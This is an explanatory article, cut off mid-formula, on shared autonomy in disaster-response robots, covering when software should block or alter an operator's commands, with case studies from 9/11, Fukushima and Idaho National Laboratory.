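# When a rescue robot should refuse its operator's commands: shared autonomy in disaster response

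## How an operator and a rescue robot share control

Urban search-and-rescue robots enter collapsed, burning or contaminated buildings ahead of people or in place of them. Nearly all depend on an operator, who drives or directs the robot from a distance and knows the site mainly through its cameras. In shared autonomy, the operator and the robot's software both influence what the robot does. Designers of such a system must decide what the software should do when the operator's command looks like a mistake.

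Suppose an operator sits in a truck outside a factory after an explosion. Inside the factory, a tracked robot has climbed partway up a slab of fallen concrete, and its nose points up at about 40 degrees. The operator's screen shows grey concrete that could as well be floor. The operator pushes the joystick forward to see past the next doorway, but a loose block lies just ahead, and the robot will tip over backwards if its tracks climb it. A sensor in the chassis measures the tilt, which the operator can't feel from the truck.

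### What the operator sees and what the robot measures

Schneider and Wildermuth (2019), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, divide rescue robots' work into monitoring for chemical or radiological hazards, inspecting damaged structures to judge whether people can safely go in, and searching for casualties. A robot that finds someone might also bring water or relay a conversation between the trapped person and a medic. Most professional ground robots in the field at that time came from bomb disposal, so they were much alike, with battery power, tracks and a manipulator arm. The operator's station typically has a joystick, video from one or more cameras, and readouts such as temperature, gas, battery level and tilt.

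The tilt may well be on the screen already, but operators watch the video, and a camera fixed to the chassis tilts with it. In *Attitude Perception of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle Using an Attitude Haptic Feedback*, Corujeira, Silva and Ventura (2018) describe the resulting "illusion of flatness", in which a slope looks level when the robot faces straight up or down it, and level ground looks sloped when the robot itself leans. They recount how a robot called Solem rolled over during the search of the World Trade Center in 2001 while its camera images gave no clue to what had happened. In *Gravity-Referenced Attitude Display for Mobile Robots*, Lewis and Wang (2007) note that reports of trouble with remotely driven robots frequently involve rollovers, and sometimes an operator who does not realise that one has occurred.

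A better display prevents some operator errors, but not all. In an experiment that Corujeira and colleagues summarise, 19 people drove a robot that can change its shape. Eleven tipped it over when the screen did not show its posture, and five when the screen did. *Situation Awareness for Variable Geometry Robots*, the UMass Lowell laboratory's own account, reports that the drop was significant and that drivers without the display tended to raise the robot upright to get their bearings, which slowed them down. Five out of 19 is still a high rate for a robot that nobody can reach to set back on its tracks.

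The robot's software works from different information. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot with four flippers, short powered tracks that swing up and down to help it over obstacles. Twenty times a second, the controller reads the body's roll and pitch, the angle of each flipper and a simple measure of whether the robot is moving. If the commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second and the robot's position has varied by less than 2 millimetres over the past half second, the software treats the robot as stuck and pushes the flippers down to free it. Software can also use motor current, which rises with load, so a jump in current with no gain in speed suggests a jammed track. Force sensors in an arm measure how hard it is pressing on a door or a beam, and a laser range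 finder measures the distance to objects that may be outside the camera's view.

The software is not a better judge than the operator in general. The robot's body hides the ground directly beneath it, so controllers that rely on a terrain map have to use earlier scans of that ground, and the stored map drifts. When Číhala and colleagues hid a log in tall grass, where the laser could not detect it, the robot got stuck on it even with the best of the map-based controllers. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remote driving over rough terrain, argues that operator and robot judge the same ground from different evidence and can reasonably reach contradictory conclusions. The survey proposes asking whether the two agree that a stretch of ground is passable, as well as the usual question of whether the robot can cross it.

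### Levels of autonomy and who may change them

Teleoperation is direct remote control in which the operator commands every movement. When the operator in the truck pushes the stick, the robot's tracks turn, and when the operator lets go, they stop. The commands travel over a communication link, a controller on the robot converts them into motor movements, and video and sensor data come back. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) lists delay, lost data packets and limited bandwidth among the problems that degrade this exchange. Even over a perfect link, the operator has to interpret the video and steer without a break.

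The level of autonomy is how much the robot decides for itself at a given moment, from nothing (teleoperation) to everything. At a middle level, the operator clicks on a point on the map and the robot finds its own way there. Researchers often number the levels. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a common ten-point scale on which the human does everything at level 1 and the robot decides and acts alone at level 10. At level 4, the robot proposes a course of action and the human can choose another. At level 6, the robot carries out its decision unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A single number can be misleading because a robot may drive itself at a high level of autonomy while the operator controls its arm manually.

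In shared control, the operator and the robot steer at the same time, and software combines their commands. For example, if the operator steers slightly off-centre towards a doorway, the software adds enough of a turn to clear the frame.

Variable autonomy is a design in which the level can change during the task, as when the operator drives by hand through rubble and then hands over a long, clear corridor. Designs differ in who may make the change. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, use "human-initiative" for systems in which only the operator can switch levels. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) gives the name "AI-initiative" to the reverse, in which only the machine can. Mixed-initiative control lets either of them do it: the robot starts driving itself when the operator stops making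 progress, and the operator takes the wheel back with a button. (Usage is not uniform. The mini-review counts shared control as a branch of variable autonomy, while Chiou and colleagues treat it as one more level that a system might switch to.)

Despite these options, rescue robots have mostly operated at the lowest levels of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to the disorder of disaster sites, the need for human judgement on questions such as whether a victim is alive, and the caution of high-risk industries. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, workers drove the robots purely by teleoperation, even though the machines had some autonomous capabilities.

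Situation awareness is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what is about to happen, a definition that goes back to the psychologist Mica Endsley. The operator in the truck would have it if they knew that the robot was on a slope, that the slope was near the robot's limit, and that another half metre would tip it. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites earlier work in which operators spent about 30 percent of their time just gaining or regaining this awareness during a time-critical search. The paper's own definition also covers what the robot must know, including any limits set by humans that may require "command noncompliance", so the idea that a rescue robot might properly refuse a command is not new.

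Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator, and it is high for someone who must steer, set four flippers and answer the radio at once. *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control* (2025) describes manual control of four flippers as extremely demanding even for an experienced operator. Automation does not always reduce the workload. In the same team's field experiments, automatic flipper control was sometimes so unreliable that compensating for its errors took nearly as much effort as moving the flippers by hand. The team estimated workload by counting the operator's commands. This measure is objective and easy to collect, but it misses the effort of watching the screen without issuing commands.

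### How NASA-TLX puts a number on workload

Most studies ask the operator instead, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA credits to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards, according to *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), which surveys 550 studies that used or reviewed the questionnaire.

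Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, set out the original scoring. The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high number always means more load, so the performance scale runs from 0 for good to 100 for poor. The operator also compares the six in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15:

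score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose a hypothetical operator gives ratings of 80 for mental demand, 70 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 40 for performance, 50 for frustration and 20 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The products add up to 990, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, called Raw TLX, which gives 53 for the same answers. A reader comparing two robot studies should check which version each used before interpreting a ten-point gap.

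Virtanen and colleagues point out two problems with the weights. An operator cannot directly mark two items as equally important, and fully consistent answers always give the item ranked last a weight of zero, however high its rating. The scale also has no natural line between acceptable and excessive scores. As a rough reference, Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work* found a mean score of 49 across studies of healthcare work in real settings and 42 in laboratory studies.

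### The forms a refusal can take

A refusal here means any case in which the robot does not carry out a command as given. In the most basic form, the robot stops. The operator pushes the stick, but the tracks stay still because software that checks each command for safety has blocked this one. Feng and colleagues note that systems differ on whether the operator may force a rejected command through. If the system allows an override, lifting the refusal takes one button press, plus the time the operator needs to realize that software is holding the robot back. Otherwise, the robot stays put until the operator commands something safer or the hazard goes away.

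Software can also alter the command, for instance by slowing the robot or turning it away from the loose block. The operator can usually regain authority just by steering. In the experiments of *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), which used a legged robot, the software's weight in the blend was normally 0.3 and fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick beyond a small dead zone, so the operator gained authority at once but never had all of it. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) allows a larger shift. Its controller computes the motion as (1 − α) times the robot's planned movement plus α times the operator's, where α rises from 0 towards 1 as the operator moves the input device more strongly. Authority starts to shift with the first movement of the hand, and a filter smooths the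 change.

In a takeover, the robot removes the operator's control and drives itself. On the slab, it might back down to level floor. Whether the operator can end a takeover depends on the design. Under the mixed-initiative scheme of Chiou and colleagues, the operator and the software can each override the other, so the operator can take back control immediately. The software can then take over again, and if this keeps happening, researchers call it a conflict for control. In an AI-initiative system, the operator has to wait until the software hands control back.

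The robot can also refuse a command and explain why, staying where it is and displaying a message such as "pitch 40 degrees, obstacle ahead, likely to tip". The operator can then choose another route or, if the system allows it, insist, perhaps because they know something the sensors have not detected. This kind of refusal takes the longest to lift, since the operator has to read the message, think and reply, so it is justified only if the mistake would do more harm than the delay. At level 6, the robot announces what it will do instead and goes ahead unless the operator objects within a fixed time, so an operator who is on the radio at that moment loses the chance to object.

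A robot may also have no command to refuse, because radio is unreliable inside buildings and metal structures and an operator can be hurt or called away. Chiou and colleagues give lost communication and an incapacitated operator as situations in which only the robot's software can switch it to autonomy. The robot might then hold still, retrace its path to where the signal was good, or carry on to the last point the operator chose. Designers have to choose the response in advance, because nobody can override it until the link returns or someone else reaches the controls, which may take seconds or the rest of the mission.

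### Two opposed worries

An operator with a poor view, whose judgement may also be impaired after a long shift, can give a joystick command that would tip the robot onto its back. If the robot obeys, the search team loses its camera inside the building, and the disabled robot may block the only way in for the next one.

A robot may also block a correct command. Feng and colleagues give the example of software that measures only shape and height, and so treats a bush as an obstacle when the robot could push through it. They warn that overriding reasonable commands reduces the operator's trust. Even a justified refusal can do harm if the operator does not recognise it as a refusal. Drury and colleagues had eight people with search-and-rescue experience drive robots through a test arena. One was certain that the robot would fit through a hole and could not understand why it would not go, because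 he or she did not know it was in "Safe" mode, which slows and stops it near obstacles. Another knew that the mode was on but could see nothing in the way. The researchers recorded 100 remarks with one interface and 92 with the other, of which 6 percent and 9.8 percent respectively showed a misunderstanding of the robot's condition or mode. The sample was small, but the participants came from the profession that would have to use such a robot.

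Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the operator and the software agree in borderline cases. They divide the difference between the points at which each would turn back by the range of values under consideration, then subtract the result from 1. If the operator's limit is 45 degrees, the software's is 35 and the range is 50, agreement is 0.8. The score can be used to estimate how often the two will disagree, but not which of them would be right.

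The limit determines which of the two mistakes will be more common. For one rescue robot, Corujeira and colleagues treated tilts of up to 35 degrees as stable, 35 to 65 degrees as a growing risk of slipping or tipping, and anything beyond that as critical. Software that refused to climb past 35 degrees would save the robot on the slab, but it would also stop an expert halfway up a 40-degree rubble pile that the robot could have crossed. With a 60-degree limit, the expert could drive the robot over the pile, but the robot on the slab would continue on to the loose block.

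## What happens when operators drive without help

Letting a robot refuse commands makes sense only if it prevents mistakes that operators make. Murphy writes in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (2019) that robot deployments at disasters have generally succeeded, and that human error accounts for more than half of the failures. The figure does not separate errors that software on the robot could catch, such as steering into a wall, from errors that it could not, such as mislabelling a batch of photographs. Accounts of individual deployments make it possible to separate them roughly.

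### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots for urban search and rescue followed the attack of 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) covers the first ten days, when rescuers still hoped to find survivors. The rescue teams called the robots out eight times, used them on four of those shifts and looked into eight voids. The average run lasted 6 minutes and 44 seconds. The robot they took most often, the micro-Tracs, was a tracked machine the size of a shoebox, built for inspecting ducts and pipes. It had a colour camera and a cable for power and control, but no tilt sensor, no odometer and no interface that would let a computer drive it.

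The operators therefore had to infer the robot's state from the video. Loose paper filled most of the voids, and on average something blocked the camera for 18 percent of a run. The camera also had no peripheral view, so robots often rolled onto an object or got trapped against one just out of frame. A later analysis of the videotapes found that the robot was either stuck with its belly on rubble or in the wrong configuration for an average of 8.9 percent of a run, or about 36 seconds in a run of average length. Robots had about one collision for every four runs. Experienced operators also spent roughly a tenth of the time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera would cancel out the change. They said they were trying anything that might improve the view.

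The loss of the Solem, a larger wireless robot, was more serious than half a minute stuck on a brick. A team chose it for one void because cranes were due to resume work in 20 minutes and it was over three times as fast as the micro-Tracs. Its radio link was intermittent for 1 minute and 40 seconds of the run, then failed completely after seven minutes, when the robot was returning and perhaps ten metres from the entrance. The safety rope broke when the crew pulled on it, and they never recovered the robot. EHS Today's *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts* reports Murphy's explanation that the antennas had shorted across steel reinforcing bars, and her view that robots need the intelligence to identify such problems. The Solem had no on-board computer, so it could not have detected the fault or backed away from the steel.

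Operators also feared tipping a robot over where nobody could reach it. The Solem's rollover was the only case, and the crew righted the robot by pulling carefully on the same rope. An earlier robot, the Urban, had software that could detect a flip and turn the robot upright, but Murphy notes that this software would not transfer readily to the Urban's successor, the PackBot. The federal rescue teams had in any case rejected the PackBot as an obvious prototype.

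The most serious error was in interpreting the video, not in driving. One void held three sets of human remains, but members of the rescue teams identified only one, despite watching the video repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida found the other two when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy blames tired eyes and an unfamiliar, broken-up scene. A robot that refused dangerous commands would not have prevented this error, but one that needed less steering might have let the operator focus more on the camera image.

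A second person, who did not use the joystick, was already correcting the robot's motion. This crew member held the cable and pulled it an average of 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. Together, that is more than two pulls a minute. The eleven recommendations in Casper and Murphy's 2003 study of the response included formal models of the robot's state, the state of the world and what the team had already observed. A robot needs at least a model of its own state to judge that a command is dangerous, and the micro-Tracs lacked the sensors for one.

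### Fukushima, 2011

Japan had built robots for nuclear emergencies after a criticality accident in 1999. *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system* (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017) reports that the robots belonging to the country's atomic energy agency were still in their shipping containers when the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The agency had lacked the money to maintain them and had no trained operators. The first robots to film inside the reactor buildings were two American PackBots donated by their manufacturer.

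One of the PackBot operators kept a blog under the initials S.H., and a journalist copied it before it disappeared from the web. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* prints long extracts in translation. The blog is one man's account, but he wrote it day by day. He trained in full protective clothing, which he said dulled his thinking, and wore three or four layers of gloves to change the robots' radio units. Just before one job, his dosimeter went off and would not stop. A radiation officer told him the settings were wrong and to carry on, so he did. He also wrote of psychological strain and, in June, of migraines.

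The controls made the driving harder. The PackBot used a game controller with one mode for driving and another for the arm. On stairs, the operator had to shift the arm to keep the robot from flipping over, so he had to switch modes in the middle of a climb while watching through a camera with a very narrow view. S.H. found one display "immensely helpful", a 3D image of the robot's posture that showed even a slight tilt, but he still had to keep the robot upright by hand. During training on a ruined office staircase with the Warrior, a 250-kilogram robot from the same manufacturer, he lost control and it slid down and punched a hole in the wall.

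Chiou and colleagues say in their paper on mixed-initiative control that the plant's workers had only brief training before they drove the robots. But according to the blog, at least one team practised on doors, rubble and stairs through May and June, often on days when the robots had no mission. By then S.H. thought that few people in the world could drive them so well. Inexperience explains some of the early difficulty, but gloves, masks and a narrow camera view hamper skilled operators too.

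Radio worked poorly inside the reactor buildings, so crews used cables, or parked one robot partway in to relay the signal to another. But a robot could drive over its own cable when it turned on a stair landing. On 23 June, a man from the operator's headquarters moved the warning cones and drove a truck back and forth over a cable that served two robots in a highly radioactive area. The link cut out two or three times. S.H. wrote that both robots would have been lost if the cable had broken.

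A cable did break four months later. Quince, a Japanese rescue robot, originally ran on radio, and TEPCO (2016), the plant's owner, lists a switch to cable among the changes made for Fukushima. A mission log by the robot's makers, fuRo's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, records five outings between June and September 2011, the first of them a failed attempt to install a water gauge. On 20 October the robot went into the unit 2 building to measure radiation on all five floors and film the fuel pool. Its communication cable was cut and it could not return. (*Japan’s Robots*, an article on the website nippon.com, calls this its maiden operation, which the log contradicts.)

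The makers fitted Quince's successors with an automatic cable winder, simpler controls and a new screen with warnings. If a cable broke again, a second robot would go in and restore communication so that both could come out together. TEPCO also lists a backup radio. All of these measures maintain or restore the operator's control, and none lets the robot drive back on its own. The operator already had a lot to watch. Nuclear Engineering International describes a Quince screen with video from seven cameras, including one pointed at the cable winder, and readings for pitch, roll, leg position and the length of cable released.

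Chiou and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, say that the Fukushima robots' autonomous functions went unused because the industry did not trust them. The blog suggests that operators might also not have missed these functions, because S.H. and his colleagues had worked at the plant and knew roughly where each of its many pipes and cables ran, which no map in the robot's memory could match.

Asama (2024) names communication failures, misoperation and radiation damage as the three direct causes of the robots' troubles at the plant. To address misoperation, Asama proposes training and interfaces that improve situation awareness, but does not propose software that would check or correct the operator.

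### The KHG exercise

Germany's nuclear industry founded KHG in 1977 to respond to accidents. KHG has a team on call around the clock and a large fleet of robots, all purely teleoperated. In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) report on a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe in which KHG trained them as operators. Conditions were far better than at Fukushima, since the operators sat in a truck with filtered air and nobody was in danger.

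The main robot was a Telemax, which has flippers for rough ground, four cameras and an arm with six joints. Its control unit has a 10-inch screen and a touch panel for switching between wheels, flippers and arm. A second, smaller robot with its own operator followed the Telemax everywhere to film it, as KHG requires on every mission.

As a warm-up, trainees drove the Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a dim gazebo, where they used the gripper to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and release a steel ball at the top. Poor light, a narrow view and lagging video made even this task stressful.

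The second mission simulated a contaminated room in a nuclear plant. The operator drove to a closed door, caught its handle with a loop of steel wire fixed to the arm, and opened it by moving the arm and reversing the whole robot at the same time. A steep ramp lay right at the sill, so the operator had to extend the flippers to cross it and retract them once the robot was inside. The operator then searched the floor through the cameras for an object the size of an AA battery, lifted the lid off a shielded container, picked up the object and put it in. To finish, the operator replaced the lid, extended the flippers, drove back through the door, closed it and retracted the flippers.

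Three operators carried out the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed a safety spotter standing near the robot to talk them through getting it out. In a real accident of this kind, nobody could have stood there, and the robot might have stayed inside with the door open. Operators also often moved the robot and its arm unnecessarily, which Chiou and colleagues took as a sign of mental and physical fatigue, which grew sharply as the mission went on.

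The exercise was realistic, but it provides only modest evidence. The trainees were roboticists new to the Telemax, and three people are too few to estimate a failure rate. They described their own fatigue. To avoid disturbing the exercise, they relied on notes, photos, videos and informal conversations, so they had no workload score to compare with other studies and no count of needless movements. The paper recommends variable autonomy, which its lead author was already developing. The exercise shows why someone might want it, but nobody drove the same course with automatic help to test whether it would have worked. The exercise does show convincingly that a good control room, a second viewpoint and a rested operator do not make this kind of task easy.

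### Why a better display is only part of the answer

Murphy groups what a robot demands of its operator under three headings. Perceptual demands come from trying to understand a distant place through cameras and a screen. Task demands come from using the robot to get the job done, and they rise with a new machine, a new mission or a harder environment. Teamwork demands come from dealing with other people, including the experts and officials who look over the operator's shoulder. Errors become likely when the total approaches or exceeds what the operator can give. Murphy draws this as two circles, but a formula can express the same idea:

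perceptual + task + teamwork demands > normal capacity − losses from fatigue and stress

An emergency can therefore cause errors even when the job is routine. Murphy's example is a drone team at the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii in 2018. The pilots were proficient and had flown together in exercises, but they worked irregular hours, at one point for more than 24 hours, and often wore respirators. They had to fly one routine mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded the images correctly. Murphy presumes someone had made a mistake in the set-up, and says the only change from the previous two days was the lack of sleep and rest. Texas A&M Engineering's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019), which reports on studies of 16 experienced pilots at three disasters, notes that the new American standard for public-safety drones did not address crew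 fatigue, partly for lack of data.

Chiou and colleagues apply the first two headings to the KHG exercise. They count the narrow camera views and unsteady video as perceptual demands, and the difficulty of controlling the robot by hand, especially its arm, as task demands. The two add up because the operator has to handle both at once. A 3D map or a better camera angle makes it easier to locate the door handle, but even with a perfect view, the operator would still have to pull with the arm while reversing the robot. Seeing the handle clearly may make steering a little easier. The operator still has to command the joints one movement at a time, though, unless software does some of the moving.

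Murphy's own earlier work gives more weight to displays and teammates. *Up from the Rubble* (Murphy and Burke, 2005) drew on three disaster responses and nine realistic exercises and concluded that the major bottleneck was building situation awareness, not autonomous navigation. Two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. Finding a victim depends on someone noticing signs of them, which a second operator helps with, while the KHG mission depended on getting a robot with an arm through a door and out again. Refusal is mainly relevant to the second kind of task, because it concerns what the robot does, not what the operator recognises.

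### Why responders distrust autonomy

Chiou and colleagues report that the professionals at KHG wanted machines that start on request and run without a break, and were wary of any new technology that had not been systematically tested. They preferred simple controls that people can learn quickly, with few or no extras. The paper also raises legal and ethical concerns about full autonomy. But in conversation, KHG's operators favoured bringing in automation gradually, with a person still in control.

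The rescuers in New York had been similarly strict. Murphy writes that they did not trust full autonomy, and that they walked away from robots several times rather than wait for one to start. The crews learned to keep the robots switched on so they could deliver a picture within two minutes of a request. In a later interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology, Murphy said that a team whose robot is not running within about 20 minutes will not be invited to the next disaster. These objections are mostly about robots that drive themselves. A robot that obeys every command except one that would tip it over requires less trust, but if it stops for no good reason during a 20-minute search, the crew will probably leave it in the truck next time.

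Murphy supports more autonomy but argues that it should be part of normal operation rather than switching on only when the operator is exhausted. An exhausted operator may not trust the handover, and supervising the software adds work when the operator is least able to handle it. Murphy also asks why anyone would reserve the software for emergencies if it were good enough to replace a person. The argument is a serious objection to controllers that take over when they detect overload, although it would be somewhat weaker if operators had practised with them on ordinary days.

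The Kilauea team also encountered what was, in effect, an unexplained refusal. One pilot started a program that should have made the drone climb and take pictures, but it simply hovered. The software was correctly enforcing an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland, which nobody had reset for the volcano. The pilot, who was short of sleep, eventually found the limit in a configuration menu.

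## Robots that stop or steer around obstacles

Unlike the fixed altitude limit that stopped the Kilauea drone, a guard against collisions can respond to the site because it uses the robot's current sensor readings. In safeguarded teleoperation, the operator drives, and software on the robot slows or stops it when a command would cause damage. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, mention a lunar rover of the 1990s whose guard made up for the delay between commands. Darvish and colleagues describe a vehicle whose guard watched for rollover, low power and stalled motors as well as collisions.

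When such a guard stops the robot, the operator can see that it has stopped, though not always why. If the software changes the command instead, the operator may not find out that the robot did something other than what they commanded.

### The Idaho robot

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government site with a large nuclear clean-up, used robots for radiation surveys before it worked on rescue robots. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Remote Robotic Sensor Deployment*, by Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and colleagues, reports that in 2001 the laboratory's staff used a robot with a gamma-ray detector to survey an area that had been off limits to people for many years. Thick concrete often blocked the video that teleoperation depends on, which gave the laboratory a reason to put more of the driving software on the robot. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue*, by Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, describes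 how the laboratory took the same model, a wheeled ATRV-Jr, to a rescue-robot competition in 2002.

The operator could choose among four modes. In teleoperation mode, the software only stopped the robot when the radio link failed. In safe mode, the operator still steered, but the robot slowed and stopped before a collision. It would also decline a task if it lacked the battery power or working sensors to do it safely. In shared mode, the robot picked its own path from what it sensed within about 6 to 10 metres, and the operator occasionally nudged it with the joystick. If something was in the way, the software prompted the operator to choose left or right. This mode differs slightly from shared control as defined earlier, because the robot does most of the steering. In autonomous mode, the operator only set tasks, such as searching an area circled on the map. The laboratory's best runs at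 the competition were mostly in shared mode.

These modes relied on sensors around the robot. A laser range finder faced forward, 17 sonar units circled the robot's middle, and touch-sensitive strips covered the front and rear. Infrared sensors on top detected anything within nine inches of the cameras. Other infrared sensors underneath pointed at the ground ahead to keep the robot from driving off a landing and down a staircase.

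The software that used these readings to prevent collisions is called guarded motion. As Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, explain, it continually works out the highest speed from which the robot could still stop about two inches (5 centimetres) short of an obstacle, and holds the robot to that speed. For an idealised robot that brakes at a constant rate and reacts instantly, with distances in metres, the calculation would be:

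highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × (distance to obstacle − 0.05))

If the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it may travel at 1 metre per second when the wall is 1.05 metres away, at 0.5 when it is 30 centimetres away, and at 0.2 when it is 9 centimetres away. Even if the operator holds the stick fully forward the whole time, the robot will slow smoothly to a stop at the same distance from the wall. The designers wanted this predictability. A robot passing beside an obstacle may slow down, but it doesn't stop.

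The screen also showed the operator a red oval on the side where an obstacle blocked the robot. Because people overlooked the ovals, the team added a joystick that resisted movement in the blocked direction and vibrated if the operator kept pushing.

### When the operator needs to hit something

A range finder cannot always distinguish a door that is ajar from a concrete wall, so a robot that always stops two inches short of obstacles cannot push the door open. Idaho's operators could therefore override guarded motion to open doors or push chairs and boxes aside.

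They still had some protection while doing so. The robot also calculated unexpected resistance from the acceleration measured by its inertial sensors, the speed and acceleration of its wheels, and the current drawn from its batteries. If the motors are straining but the robot is hardly moving, something is resisting it. The operator could set a resistance limit, and the robot would halt when the resistance exceeded it. The robot could therefore push an empty box aside but would stop against a jammed door. The limit worked even in teleoperation mode, when the collision guard was off.

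In a wrecked building, a robot sometimes has to touch obstacles to do its job, so a fixed veto on contact would block some necessary commands. The resistance limit gives the operator a different test for danger. In the words of the competition paper, the robot has "the power to refuse" dangerous commands, but the operator can override it and adapt the guard to the task.

One drawback of this arrangement is that whoever switches the guard off has to remember to switch it back on. Bruemmer and colleagues themselves list confusion about the current mode as a risk of any system with several modes. The resistance limit also protects the robot better than it protects anyone nearby, because a box that slides easily will not trigger it, even if there is a casualty on the other side.

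Operators could also clash with software that moved the robot without their approval. In an early version of shared mode, the robot automatically started a "get unstuck" routine whenever it judged that it was trapped. Some users found this confusing, and video recordings showed them and the robot fighting for control. The team changed the software so that the operator had to approve the routine first.

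### What the Idaho experiments measured

In *I call shotgun!*, Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) reported that more than 100 novices performed better with the robot "in the driver's seat", and best when they concentrated on the search and gave only intermittent directions. The 2005 paper appears to describe the same study in more detail. The 107 participants were visitors to the laboratory's science exposition, aged 3 to 78, with a mean age of 14. Each had 60 seconds, and no practice, to find five objects (two mannequins, a stuffed dog, a broken robot and a mock explosive) in an arena with office dividers and pylons. People assigned to shared mode found an average of 2.87 objects, significantly more than the 2.35 found by people in safe mode.

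A remark by a rescuer in Drury and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason. After driving for a while, the rescuer admitted losing sight of the actual task, finding victims, because navigating took so much attention. But participants had only a minute to practise with an unfamiliar joystick, which also favours any mode that requires less steering. An experienced operator might not have gained as much.

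The third Idaho experiment was longer and harder. It used 20 teams of six people, mostly high-school students, at the St. Louis Science Center. Two people on each team drove, two worked the camera, and two navigated with the robot's map and a printed one that marked three mannequins. The team had to get all three mannequins into the camera's view. Teams in shared mode averaged 466.8 seconds and 16.8 driving errors, against 641.1 seconds and 25.1 errors in safe mode. An error was counted when the joystick vibrated because the driver was pushing towards something the robot had already refused to approach.

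Shared-mode teams made fewer errors largely because they drove for less time. Dividing by the mean times gives about 2.2 errors a minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode. Letting the robot lead got the teams to the mannequins sooner, but it barely changed how often they triggered the guard. Some drivers came to trust the robot more than their teammates. When the others told them to turn, they refused, saying it was better to let the robot choose.

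The experiments are evidence for letting the robot lead the driving, at least with novices in an indoor arena. They don't measure how many collisions the guard prevented or how many useful movements it blocked, because both safe mode and shared mode prevented collisions and no group drove in plain teleoperation.

Operators can fail to understand a refusal when the camera doesn't show the obstacle. Bruemmer and colleagues describe a robot approaching a doorway in safe mode. The door frame leaves the camera's view well before the robot reaches it, so the operator sees the next room and assumes the robot is already through. When the robot stops to avoid hitting the frame, the screen indicates an obstacle in front, but the video shows open floor.

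The team's second experiment tested a 3D map as a remedy. Sixty-four visitors to the science centre, mostly high-school students, had three minutes in safe mode to explore as much of a maze as they could. Half had video, and half had a 3D map instead, built from the same laser data that the guard used. The joystick vibrated an average of 14.29 times with video and 11.00 times with the map. The groups explored about equally well. The map also needed only about 64,000 bits per second, compared with 3 million for the video alone, which is useful inside a concrete building.

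The advantage was less clear with actual rescuers. In the experiment by Drury and colleagues, one interface centred on a 3D map and the other on video. Participants showed that they correctly understood the obstacles around the robot in 29.3 percent of their remarks with the video interface, compared with 12 percent with the map. The map was slightly better for knowing where the robot was. The two interfaces differed in many other ways, so the result does not show that maps are worse. Still, a display that helps students in a maze may not help rescuers in the same way. The Idaho team had chosen novices because it wanted to study general principles rather than one profession's needs.

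### How a blend works

Guarded motion leaves the steering to the operator and only limits it. In blended steering, the operator and the software each produce a complete command, and the robot carries out a weighted average. Darvish and colleagues give the standard formula:

output = (1 − a) × operator command + a × robot command

Here *a* is the robot's share of control, from 0 (teleoperation) to 1 (the robot drives alone). Suppose the operator commands 0.8 metres per second straight ahead. The software has detected a pillar and proposes a speed of 0.4 metres per second and a left turn of 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) per second. With *a* at 0.5, the speed is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 metres per second, and the turn is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 radians per second. The robot slows a little and curves left, though less sharply than the software proposed. With *a* at 0.25, it would go at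 0.7 metres per second and turn at 0.15 radians per second, which might not be enough to miss the pillar.

In the lunar-assembly controller mentioned earlier, the weight depends on how strongly the operator moves the input device. A common alternative is to base it on how confident the software is that it knows what the operator wants:

a = max(0, 1 − d/D)

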